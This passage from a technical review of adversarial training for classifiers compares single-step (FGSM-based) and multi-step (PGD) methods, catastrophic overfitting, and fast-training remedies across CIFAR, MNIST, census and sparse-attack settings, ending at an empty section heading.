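Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, measured the effect in a collapsed network trained at a fixed ε of 8/255. They attacked it with FGSM steps of many lengths. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. When they stepped in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The real curve is less regular than the toy one, but in both, a longer step can do less harm than a shorter one.

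They also compared the gradient that FGSM uses with the gradient at the finished example. In the toy example, the two point in opposite directions. In a real network, the cosine between them fell towards zero when training collapsed. In one run, it began to fall at about batch 3,775, roughly 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. A second gradient therefore adds information just when the first becomes unreliable. FGSM training can get this second gradient with almost no extra computation during the weight update, but doesn't use it to move the example.

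Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, tracked how much harm the training attack does. They divided the loss on the attacked images by the loss on the originals:

$$R_\varepsilon=\frac{\text{loss on attacked images}}{\text{loss on original images}}$$

In the toy example, this ratio is 1 for FGSM and 8.5 for the attack with steps of 0.25. Vivek and Babu trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Under single-step training, the ratio rose, then fell, and was below 1 after about 2,000 updates, so the attack was making the images easier to classify. Under multi-step training, the ratio rose and levelled off.

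They also kept a fixed set of FGSM examples made against a separate, ordinary network. When the ratio began to fall in single-step training, the loss on these examples began to rise. The network was getting worse even at FGSM examples when they were made against a different network. There was no such rise in multi-step training.

These results suggest a remedy that takes less computation, which is to keep the single gradient and vary the length of the step. Kim and colleagues proposed a method that looks for a suitable length for each image. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* tested this method with a learning rate that rises and then falls. It reached 38.39% accuracy under PGD-50 on CIFAR-10 but collapsed to 0.03% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Teymourian and colleagues draw the step sizes at random and shorten them when the two gradients point in different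 directions. They report that this consistently prevented the collapse, so several steps are not the only way to avoid it.

Still, changing the length of a single step cannot help when the harmful examples lie in another direction. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and larger perturbations aligned less with that gradient. Unlike a single step from the original image, an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step can turn towards such examples.

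### What changes with the starting point

The main evidence for the premise about variety is an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each run started at a new random point in the ball and continued until the loss stopped rising. For any one image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The losses were also much lower on PGD-trained networks than on ordinary ones, so the training had protected these images against far more starting points than it had used.

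The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. PGD had found many different examples with nearly the same loss.

The angles are weaker evidence of variety than they seem. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always at about 90° to each other, so the runs were already that far apart when they started. The end points could also share a small but important component that a network might learn to recognise. If each perturbation had a component along one common direction, a fifth as long as the perturbation itself, and the rest were unrelated, the cosine between two perturbations would be 0.04 and the angle would be 87.7°.

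Mądry and colleagues also made a more informative measurement, of the loss along the straight line between pairs of end points. The loss was lower in the middle but still well above the loss at a random point in the ball. At the midpoint, any part that the two perturbations share keeps its full size, while the parts they don't share are halved. The lower loss therefore suggests that the unshared parts matter, though the remaining loss is consistent with a shared part mattering too.

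The clustered losses also help explain why Mądry and colleagues used a new starting point on each pass through the data rather than restarting PGD within a batch. Ten restarts would make the attack take ten times as much computation. If nearly every start leads to a similar loss, the extra runs would rarely find examples with much higher loss, and the network still trains on examples from different starts over many passes.

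Suppose 1% of starts lead to a kind of example that the others miss. In 200 passes, a given image has an 87% chance of receiving such an example at least once. But the 200 runs attack 200 different versions of the network, so they aren't equivalent to 200 restarts against the final one. The network has to retain what it learns from a rare example until the next one, and the experiment with restarts doesn't test whether it does.

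### Could the network still learn a cue?

Variety alone doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples contain no cue to the label. FGSM examples also differ from image to image and change with the network's weights, yet He and colleagues found that a collapsed network could infer the label from them.

A better argument is that PGD responds to the cue during its search. Suppose a network starts to recognise PGD's perturbations, which lowers the loss around the points where the attack usually ends. FGSM can't adjust to this because it computes its only gradient before reaching those points. PGD computes its later gradients close to the end point, and if they point away from the region of low loss, the next step leaves it. PGD computes no gradient after its last step, which was 2/255 in the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues, compared with 8/255 for FGSM. A cue could survive only if it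 appeared within that distance, or if it lay in a region that the gradients don't lead out of.

Nobody has directly measured this mechanism in these experiments, but one result fits the argument well. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD examples, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make networks of that size accurate. If PGD's perturbations had contained an easy cue for the label, even a small network might have used it.

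Zhao and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD training more directly, using similarity measurements. The two methods followed similar trends between classes. Within a class, PGD's perturbations and adversarial examples were more alike than FGSM's, but the network's predictions on those examples were much less uniform.

If more varied perturbations prevented the collapse, PGD's perturbations should be less alike than FGSM's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that several steps of search may find directions that are more meaningful for a class as a whole, so that images of the same class receive similar changes. That is plausible, but they also take the less uniform predictions as a sign that PGD uses a wider variety of directions, and conclude that FGSM's restricted directions cause the collapse. This is hard to reconcile with their own measurement of the perturbations.

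A simpler explanation for the predictions is that a collapsed network classifies most FGSM examples correctly, so images of one class mostly get the same prediction. PGD examples still cause errors, and the network assigns different images to different wrong classes. Uniform predictions would then indicate that FGSM no longer causes many errors, whatever its perturbations look like.

The low similarity of the FGSM perturbations may also result from the collapse. Zhao and colleagues examined a network trained on single-step attacks with random starts at ε = 16/255. The perturbations for different classes formed separate groups at epoch 5, while training was stable, but these groups overlapped completely at epoch 20, after the collapse. A collapsed network's gradients point in nearly unrelated directions even at neighbouring inputs, so its perturbations should be scattered.

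On this reading, the comparison supports the premise about curvature but not the one about variety. It agrees with the corner experiment of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who concluded that the iterative search was what mattered and that diversity was not crucial. Whether PGD's examples are too narrow to protect against other attacks is a separate dispute.

### Two steps instead of one

*Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* compared FGSM training with training on two, four and eight steps of PGD to find how many steps it takes to avoid the collapse, using ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. FGSM training collapsed on both datasets, after 19 epochs on CIFAR-10. None of the multi-step runs collapsed, and more steps gave higher robust accuracy.

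The paper also reports tests of finished networks against stronger attacks. The table gives the training time and the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly after 60 epochs. PGD-50 used ten random restarts.

| Trained with | Unmodified images | Under PGD-50 | Under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 121 |
| FGSM with a random start | 78.58 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 123 |
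| PGD-2 | 87.72 | 42.98 | 41.87 | 179 |
| PGD-7 | 84.76 | 48.95 | 46.88 | 464 |

The PGD attacks used a random start and plain FGSM did not, but this can't account for the difference, because FGSM with a random start collapsed as well.

Shorter steps might account for some of the protection. In the comparison of two, four and eight steps, the two-step attack moved 4/255 at a time, so it followed each gradient for half the distance that FGSM does. In the toy example, a step of half the full length reaches the peak, while two full steps achieve nothing. The experiment changed both the number of gradients and the step length, so training with two steps of 8/255 would help to separate their effects.

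Two steps may also be too few in a harder setting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained PGD-2 networks successfully at ε = 8/255, again with half-length steps, but the method collapsed at larger ε.

A model can also avoid the collapse and still be less robust than it could be. Neither PGD-2 nor PGD-7 training collapsed, but PGD-7 training gave about six percentage points higher accuracy under PGD-50, with somewhat lower accuracy on unmodified images. The gain in robustness probably came from harmful examples that the longer attack found and the shorter one missed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a similar gap at ε = 16/255. Single-step training with a random start, stopped before it collapsed, reached 22.24% accuracy under their 50-step attack, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

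### How close does PGD get to the worst case?

To block the one-step shortcut, an attack only has to find some harmful change in Δ, not necessarily the worst one, whenever a hump like the one in the toy example appears. The outer update can then flatten the hump. There is strong evidence that PGD finds such changes at ordinary values of ε, but much weaker evidence that it finds the worst one.

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD-7 classified 50.0% of test images correctly under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Their FGSM-trained network had fallen to 0% when the attack changed from FGSM to PGD-20. The PGD-trained network also classified 46.8% correctly under a 30-step attack with a different loss, so it had clearly learned to resist more than its own training attack.

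But the difference between 50.0% and 45.8% isn't negligible. About one in twelve of the images that seemed safe under PGD-7 were not safe under the same kind of attack with more steps.

On MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues allowed much larger changes, their PGD-trained network classified 93.2% of images correctly under one run of 40-step PGD. Adding 20 restarts lowered this to 90.4%, and also increasing the steps to 100 lowered it to 89.3%. Tightly clustered losses therefore don't mean that one run is as good as many. A small difference in loss can decide whether the network misclassifies an image, and a few images can't represent a whole test set.

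A loss that has stopped rising also doesn't show that the attack has found the strongest adversarial example, because a search can level off at a low peak in any network. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and recorded every step of PGD-20 on 3,000 images per network. The loss levelled off before the attack ended, but the average loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked much the same for PGD-trained networks whose robust accuracy differed substantially. The study covers only one architecture.

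The 100,000 restarts make it unlikely that PGD often misses a much higher peak on the images tested. The experiment would have had about a 4% chance of missing such a peak if one start in 30,000 led to it, and about a 90% chance if only one in a million did. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated, much higher peaks may exist. All the runs used the same kind of search on the same loss, so their agreement is weak evidence about peaks that this search cannot reach.

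## Is it the extra steps or the fresh examples that help?

The attack in PGD training computes more gradients than the one in plain FGSM training, takes shorter steps and usually starts from a random point. Plain FGSM training also uses fresh examples and still collapses, so fresh examples aren't enough, but they could be necessary. One can test this by keeping the PGD attack but reusing its old examples, and test whether the extra steps are necessary by removing them while keeping the examples fresh.

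### Examples computed once and stored

A linear classifier shows what can go wrong when a developer trains on stored perturbations. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x, where w is its weights. The most harmful change moves every feature by ε against the label, so δ = −yε sign(w). If the developer now trains new weights v on these stored examples, the score in favour of the correct label is

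$$y\,v\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,v\cdot x-\varepsilon\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$$

If the attack runs again against v, the score is

$$y\,v\cdot x-\varepsilon\sum_j |v_j|$$

The fresh attack always lowers the score, but the stored one raises it wherever v has the opposite sign to w. Training can therefore reduce the loss by flipping the signs of weights in w, so that the classifier uses the stored shift to predict the label. More attack steps wouldn't help, because on a linear classifier PGD ends at the same δ as FGSM.

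In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) ran this comparison on census records, using them to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker could change six numerical features, such as age and weekly hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) under PGD-10, in percent.

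| Model | No adversarial training | Stored PGD examples | New PGD examples at each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 64.12 | 29.58 | 71.88 |
| Small neural network | 62.75 | 4.45 | 74.20 |

Training on stored examples was much worse than no adversarial training. A model that had merely failed to become robust should have scored about as well as the undefended one, so the stored examples probably taught these models something harmful, as in the linear calculation. A curved loss cannot be the general explanation, because the problem also appeared in logistic regression, whose scores are linear in the input. The small network scored 78.61% on unmodified records, slightly better than the network trained on new examples, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The experiment is small, and Rivas and Frank kept only averages for the stored-example runs,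 so the variation between runs is unknown.

Other work also suggests that fresh examples help. In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, retrained networks resisted about 90% of the stored examples, but new adversarial examples were still easy to find. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) studied text models, using attacks that replace words with synonyms. Generating examples at every training step improved robustness significantly, while generating them once did about as well as random synonym replacement.

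### Free adversarial training

Between stored and fully fresh examples there are methods that update a perturbation a little at a time. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, designed one to save computation. A single backward pass through a network can give both the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels, so their method uses each pass twice:

1. Draw a batch of images and add the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch, or zero for the first batch.
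2. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, then both gradients.
3. Use the first gradient to update the weights.
4. Use the sign of the second to move δ by ε, and clip it to the ball.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the batch has had m updates, then draw the next batch.

Shafahi and colleagues train the network on the same images m times in a row and divide the number of passes through the data by m, so the total number of weight updates stays the same. The perturbation δ may change between repeats, depending on the gradient. Each change uses a gradient from just before the latest weight update, so δ is always slightly out of date. It is also coarse, because it starts at zero and moves in steps of ε, which means each pixel's change is always −ε, 0 or ε.

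On CIFAR-10, more replays mostly increased robustness, whereas they should have reduced it if training repeatedly on the same images caused the network to overfit to the attack. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 33.92% with m = 2 to 46.82% with m = 8, then fell slightly to 46.31% with m = 10. PGD-7 training reached 45.84% and took 5,418 minutes, compared with 785 for replay training with m = 8. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 91.45% with m = 2 to 83.94% with m = 10. On ImageNet, accuracy on both attacked and unmodified images fell once m exceeded 4.

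*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that the replays in free training hardly change the points where it samples the perturbation. This can happen because a pixel already at the limit stays there until its gradient changes sign. The network may therefore see less variety than the m updates suggest.

To test the effect of the carried-over perturbation on its own, Wong and colleagues trained with FGSM and started each attack from the previous batch's perturbation. They reached 42.37% robust accuracy, slightly less than with a random start. Because that perturbation was made for different images, it is unlikely to work as a partly finished attack and probably acts much like a random start.

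They also reran free training and PGD training with a faster learning-rate schedule. Under their 50-step attack, PGD-7 training reached 50.69% accuracy, while free training reached 46.18% and FGSM with a random start and a step of 10/255 reached 46.06%. So free training had appeared to match PGD partly because of the original schedule, and the extra steps added about 4.5 percentage points here.

### Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

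Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, keep a separate perturbation for every training image. Their method, ATTA, relies on a network changing little between neighbouring epochs. They made adversarial examples against the networks from the three preceding epochs and tested them on the current one. Their two transfer scores, one for errors and one for loss, were both above 0.93, where the maximum is about 1, and were higher than for networks from separate training runs.

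ATTA loads an image's saved perturbation and applies the same random crop and flip to both. It then takes k gradient steps against the current weights, clips the result to the ball around the original image, and updates the weights. It then undoes the crop and flip and saves the new perturbation. On CIFAR-10, it starts over from a small random perturbation every ten epochs, because the weights change so fast early in training that old perturbations stop being useful.

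On CIFAR-10, taking one attack step per epoch and accumulating the steps over ten epochs produced about as much loss as 12 steps of ordinary PGD. A network trained this way reached 50.96% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.07% for PGD-10 training and 22.3% for training on one fresh step. The advantage over PGD-10 may come from the training schedule. ATTA with ten steps computes as many gradients per batch as PGD-10, but it took 690 minutes instead of 2,027. The PGD baseline therefore probably ran for many more epochs, and long training can itself lower robust accuracy on test images.

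Aligning the perturbation with the image mattered a lot. When Zheng and colleagues carried perturbations over without undoing the crop and flip, accuracy under PGD-20 fell to 42.55%. A misplaced perturbation is a poor starting point for an attack with only one step to correct it.

ATTA trains on perturbations built up over many epochs, yet it avoids the failure of stored examples, probably because it keeps correcting them. In the linear example, if a weight changed sign and the old shift became a cue for the label, the next gradient step would move that feature the other way. With one step of 0.015 per epoch and a limit of 0.031, ATTA needs about four epochs to move a pixel from one edge of the ball to the other, so a misleading part of the perturbation wouldn't last long.

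Free training and ATTA both suggest that an attack needn't start from scratch at every update, as long as it responds to the current weights. How often it must respond is still unclear. A researcher could test this by updating ATTA's perturbations every two, five or twenty epochs and leaving everything else unchanged.

### Fresh examples without the extra steps

The reverse test is to keep making new examples but take only one gradient step. FGSM with a random start can work at ε = 8/255. Wong and colleagues checked that its robustness was real by training small networks on MNIST with ε at 0.3 and computing the exact share of images that the networks classified correctly under every change of up to 0.1. This was 96.8% for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training with 40 steps. Because the check doesn't search with gradients, gradient masking can't have inflated the result, but the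 check was only possible for small networks and the smaller ε.

At larger ε a random start is no longer enough, and other remedies make the loss smoother. One of them, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign, penalises poor gradient alignment. This favours a loss that a single step can follow, without adding steps to the attack. But lowering the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, so training takes about three times as much computation as plain FGSM training.

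de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a cheaper method, N-FGSM. It adds strong noise to the image first and then takes one full FGSM step from the noisy point:

$$x' = x+\eta+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)$$

Each component of η is random between −2ε and 2ε, and the method doesn't clip the result back to the ball around x. Clipping would remove part of the gradient step and leave a perturbation closer to plain noise. In the paper's experiments at ε = 8/255, clipping clearly lowered robust accuracy.

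N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. If the noise and the gradient signs are unrelated, the average squared change per pixel is (2ε)²/3 + ε², so the perturbation's length over d pixels is about 1.53ε√d, compared with about 0.89ε√d for the usual random start. N-FGSM's gradient step alone is as long as plain FGSM's, yet it avoids the collapse in settings where the usual random start fails.

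de Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss. When they plotted the loss around images after training, N-FGSM's surface looked similar to GradAlign's, while the surfaces for plain FGSM and for FGSM with a random start were distorted. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached a similar method from the other direction. They simplified GradAlign by comparing the network's output scores instead of its gradients, then found that they could drop the comparison too and keep only the noise.

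N-FGSM also trains on a larger perturbation set, with some pixels as far as 3ε from the original, and part of its benefit could come from this. That explanation is less likely because de Jorge and colleagues report that other methods gain nothing from stronger attacks alone.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's single-step method relies on smoothness more directly. It makes a perturbation δ with a random start and one gradient step, then compares the network's output scores on the original images, z, with those on the attacked images, z′. For a batch of B images, the training loss is

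$$\mathrm{CE}(z,y)+\frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z-Z'\|_*+\mu\,\|z-z'\|_2^2$$

The cross-entropy CE applies only to the original images. The last term penalises differences between the two sets of scores for each image. The middle term penalises differences across the whole batch, measured by the nuclear norm (the sum of singular values) of Z − Z′, where Z and Z′ are the matrices of scores. Both weights, γ and μ, grow during training.

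This method is strong but unstable. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the other two reached about 50.7%. Pan therefore added a safeguard that tests the network with PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images after each epoch. If accuracy is more than eight percentage points below the best so far, the safeguard replaces the weights with their running average. Resets are at least three epochs apart and limited to five in total. With this safeguard, four runs averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack and none collapsed.

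The best evidence for the reset is a pair of runs that were identical up to epoch 18. The first run, with a threshold of eight points, reset in time and finished at 50.61%. The second, with a threshold of ten, did not reset at the first drop. It reset an epoch later from an average that had already deteriorated, and finished at 7.94%. Resetting the second run at a fixed epoch, with no PGD test to trigger it, also worked and gave 49.99%, but choosing that epoch required knowing when the run would collapse.

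Only one of the four main runs used a reset, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. One seed that collapsed without the safeguard survived with it even though no reset occurred, so the reset can't explain that success. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run can change whether it collapses, and that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one collapsed run without the safeguard, PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images stayed high throughout, so the test would not have triggered a reset.

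The method still uses a ten-step attack to determine when to reset, but the network never trains on that attack's examples. Training can therefore reach high robustness without multi-step examples, though this doesn't show that a developer can avoid multi-step attacks altogether.

### What the benchmark compares

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained networks of the same size for 100 epochs with each of about twenty methods, all at ε = 8/255. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, and training time on CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The last row comes from Pan's later experiments with the same protocol.

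| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 | 32 |
| Free training | 44.34 | 21.76 | 13.51 | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 | 32 |
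| One step with penalties and resets | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 | 63 |

NuAT uses the nuclear-norm penalty that Pan later adopted, and LIET is meant to remove label information from single-step training. Both scored more than five points above plain PGD on CIFAR-10, which seems to show that extra steps are unnecessary or even harmful.

Weight averaging probably explains most of this gap. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing to every method, but they also list PGD with weight averaging separately, and it scored six points higher than plain PGD. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD used 1.30 GB of memory at its peak, while PGD with averaging and plain FGSM each used 1.39 GB, so the single-step methods appear to have used averaged weights while plain PGD did not. If so, the fair comparison is with PGD with averaging, which scored 50.49%, and the best single-step methods match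 multi-step training instead of beating it. Label smoothing may also have differed, and the benchmark doesn't test its effect separately.

The choice of checkpoint also matters, because it can hide a collapse. For every method, Pan and Yao's benchmark uses the checkpoint that did best under PGD-10 on validation images, which may not be the final one. Plain FGSM scored 37.28% on CIFAR-10, although FGSM training at this ε normally ends near zero. Pan attributes the score to the averaged weights, which collapsed much later than the current weights or not at all.

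The leading single-step methods also use penalties that the PGD baseline lacks, and such penalties can help multi-step training too. TRADES, for example, penalises a network for giving different predictions on original and attacked images. Zheng and colleagues found that PGD-10 training reached 47.07% accuracy against PGD-20 alone and 56.6% with TRADES. To isolate the value of the extra steps, a benchmark would have to keep the penalty, averaging and label smoothing the same and change only the attack.

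N-FGSM comes closer to such a test because it has no penalty of this kind. It scored 2.7 points below PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 and about one point below on Tiny-ImageNet. So extra steps seem to help, but most of the robustness at this ε does not require them.

### Where one step still fails

Methods that work on CIFAR-10 can fail on harder datasets. NuAT scored 14.41% on CIFAR-100, about half as much as PGD with weight averaging. With its CIFAR-10 settings, Pan's method scored 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, and it recovered only after a large cut in the weight of the nuclear-norm term. GradAlign lost its speed advantage on Tiny-ImageNet, where it took about 599 minutes to train, compared with 476 for PGD.

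Some methods are also unreliable from run to run. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs. PGD with weight averaging varied by only 0.15 points.

The benchmark doesn't include larger perturbations, which are a harder test. De Jorge and colleagues found that FGSM with a random start collapsed at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 6/255 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found it usable up to 9/255 on CIFAR-10, so whether it collapses depends on the training setup as well as ε. They found that free training also failed at larger ε. Varying the step length, as Kim and colleagues proposed, didn't always prevent collapse in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments. ZeroGrad, another single-step method, did prevent it with suitable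 settings, but produced less robust models than N-FGSM, especially at large ε.

N-FGSM and GradAlign did better at large ε in those comparisons, but both need suitable settings. N-FGSM needs more noise as ε grows. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments at 16/255, a penalty like GradAlign's failed in all three runs. Pan tested the reset only at 8/255. The reset can work at larger ε only if the averaged weights are still robust when the current weights begin to fail.

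## Can a network overfit even to a multi-step attack?

A network can overfit to a multi-step attack. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained a network on a ten-step attack, and it still resisted that attack but lost nearly all its robustness to a stronger one. The number of steps therefore doesn't reliably show whether an attack is safe to train on, although *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* states that PGD training doesn't have this overfitting problem.

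### Ten steps in the ℓ1 ball

Croce and Hein's attacker works in an ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the changes to all pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and the limit was ε = 12. The attacker can therefore switch 12 values from 0 to 1, or move all 3,072 by about one brightness level each. The allowed perturbations range from very sparse to very diffuse.

Gradient steps favour the sparse changes. If the loss were linear, the best step in the ℓ1 ball would spend the whole budget on the one value with the largest gradient:

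$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)\,e_j,\qquad j=\arg\max_i |g_i|$$

Here g is the gradient and e_j changes only value j. No value can move by 12, so the attack has to move on to the value with the next largest gradient until it has used up the budget. Croce and Hein calculated that for images with random pixel values the best step changes about 25 values on average.

They trained with SLIDE, an ℓ1 version of PGD by Tramèr and Boneh. Each step changes a fixed share of the values, normally the 1% with the largest gradients, or about 31 values. Ten steps can change at most about 310 values, a tenth of the image, and fewer if some values are selected more than once. SLIDE also uses less than its full perturbation budget, because it projects onto the ℓ1 ball and then clips each value to between 0 and 1, which shrinks the perturbation. In Croce and Hein's simulation, steps that changed fewer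 than 50 values ended far inside the ball, while an exact projection kept them on its surface.

The network trained on ten-step SLIDE at first resisted both SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD, a stronger attack that Croce and Hein ran for 100 steps. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell close to 0%, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high on both training and test images. The same pattern occurs when FGSM training collapses.

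Training with SLIDE steps that changed 5% of the values avoided the collapse, but robust accuracy was only around 50%. Training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD gave 59.7% robust accuracy under the worst of several attacks. ℓ1-APGD uses the exact projection, starts with steps that change many values, and then adjusts that number based on the best perturbation found so far.

Croce and Hein suggest that SLIDE's examples all have about the same sparsity, so training never explores the whole perturbation set, but they say they have no final explanation. Later work supports part of this suggestion. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) report in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that other researchers found that the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack produces non-sparse perturbations that SLIDE misses.

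But a lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, because SLIDE at 5% also uses a fixed sparsity and didn't cause a collapse. It can reach half the image in ten steps, so coverage may matter more than variety. ℓ1-APGD changes the sparsity, step size and projection together, so its success doesn't show which of them helped. Training on SLIDE at 1% with the exact projection would test the effect of the projection separately.

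The attack that led to the collapse does well against networks that have already been trained. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with five sparsity settings against 12 such networks, and 1% was the strongest setting on eight of them. An attack's success against trained networks therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe to train on.

### Long steps and few steps

Multi-step training can also collapse in the ℓ∞ ball. A study by He and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 with PGD, varying the number and length of the steps. Adding steps didn't prevent the collapse when each step was 12/255 or longer. Lengthening the steps while keeping their number fixed first raised robust accuracy, then lowered it, eventually to nearly zero. They reported each network's lowest PGD-10 accuracy in the second half of training, so a network that collapsed during that period and then recovered would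 also count as a failure.

In another experiment at the same ε, He and colleagues ran seven steps of PGD and then took one FGSM step from the result. Training still collapsed even though the attack computed eight gradients. The network sometimes regained its robustness for a while. They conclude that a large final step can leak the label to the network even from a good starting point.

The length of the last step may explain both results, because PGD computes no gradient after that step and so can't correct it. When the last step is long, the attack can step past the harmful examples to a point that the network classifies correctly, as in the toy example with full-size steps.

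Two steps can be too few to prevent overfitting, even when each covers only half the distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five networks with each method and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. The table gives average robust accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five networks.

| Dataset and ε | PGD-2 | PGD-2 with GradAlign | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
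| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.43 ± 0.40 | 47.76 ± 0.77 | 50.04 ± 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 9.92 ± 14.00 | 29.80 ± 0.42 | 33.24 ± 0.52 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 47.28 ± 0.26 | 47.02 ± 0.83 | 52.08 ± 0.49 |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 14.30 ± 13.34 | 31.26 ± 0.24 | 38.32 ± 0.38 |

The large deviations suggest that some PGD-2 runs collapsed and others didn't. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, for example, two networks at about 25% and three at zero would give nearly the reported figures. GradAlign, the penalty for poor gradient alignment, made no real difference at 8/255 but restored most of the lost robustness at larger ε. This suggests that two-step training fails for much the same reason as one-step training, but at a larger ε.

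These limits depend on the training setup. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) also used PGD-2 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, with a step size of 20/255, well above the size at which He and colleagues saw every run fail. The network still kept 24.76% accuracy under PGD-50 and 16.49% under AutoAttack. But it had started with ordinary training and was then trained adversarially for only 30 epochs, while He and colleagues trained for 100. He and colleagues also turned off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in their FGSM experiments to make the collapse easier to reproduce, and they say their PGD setup was only slightly different.

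Andriushchenko and Flammarion also note that PGD-2 training collapsed for Qin and colleagues but not in their own experiments. They think their learning-rate schedule may have helped by acting like early stopping.

### Attacks that change only a few pixels

An ℓ0 attacker may change a limited number of pixels by any amount. The attack must choose which pixels to change, and it can fail by choosing the wrong ones.

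Zhong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a sparse version of PGD and tested them with a combination of sparse attacks that could change 20 pixels. Training with one-step attacks gave 0.0% robust accuracy, and training with 20-step attacks gave 36.2%. They then looked for harmful examples on the straight line from each image to its one-step example. The network trained with one-step attacks classified 77.5% of the original images correctly, at least 69.1% at every point they tested along the line, and 90.4% of the one-step examples themselves.

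Unlike in many ℓ∞ collapses, accuracy did not dip deeply between the original image and the attacked one. The harmful examples changed different pixels, so a shorter step in the same direction wouldn't have found them. Zhong and colleagues report that GradAlign, adaptive step sizes and carrying perturbations over between epochs were ineffective or insufficient here. They had more success with soft labels and a loss that balances accuracy on original and attacked images.

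They also give a theoretical reason why this setting is hard. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst changes to the same image for two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. If the network's outputs are smooth enough, the gradients of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights satisfy

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+B\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+C$$

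where L_ε is the worst-case loss and A, B and C are constants. The first term shrinks when the weights barely change, but the second may not, because a small update can make an entirely different set of pixels the worst one. The possible distance between δ₁ and δ₂ is much larger for ℓ0 than for the other norms at their usual ε. This is only an upper bound, so it shows that large jumps are possible, not that they happen often.

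These collapses show what goes wrong in ℓ0 with one-step training, but not that multi-step training can fail there too. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) gives more direct evidence, finding that networks trained on PGD₀, an earlier form of PGD for ℓ0, had poor robustness to a range of attacks, especially the combined one. But low robustness at the end of training doesn't show that the networks had collapsed, since PGD₀ may have been too weak from the start.

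### Keeping up with the network

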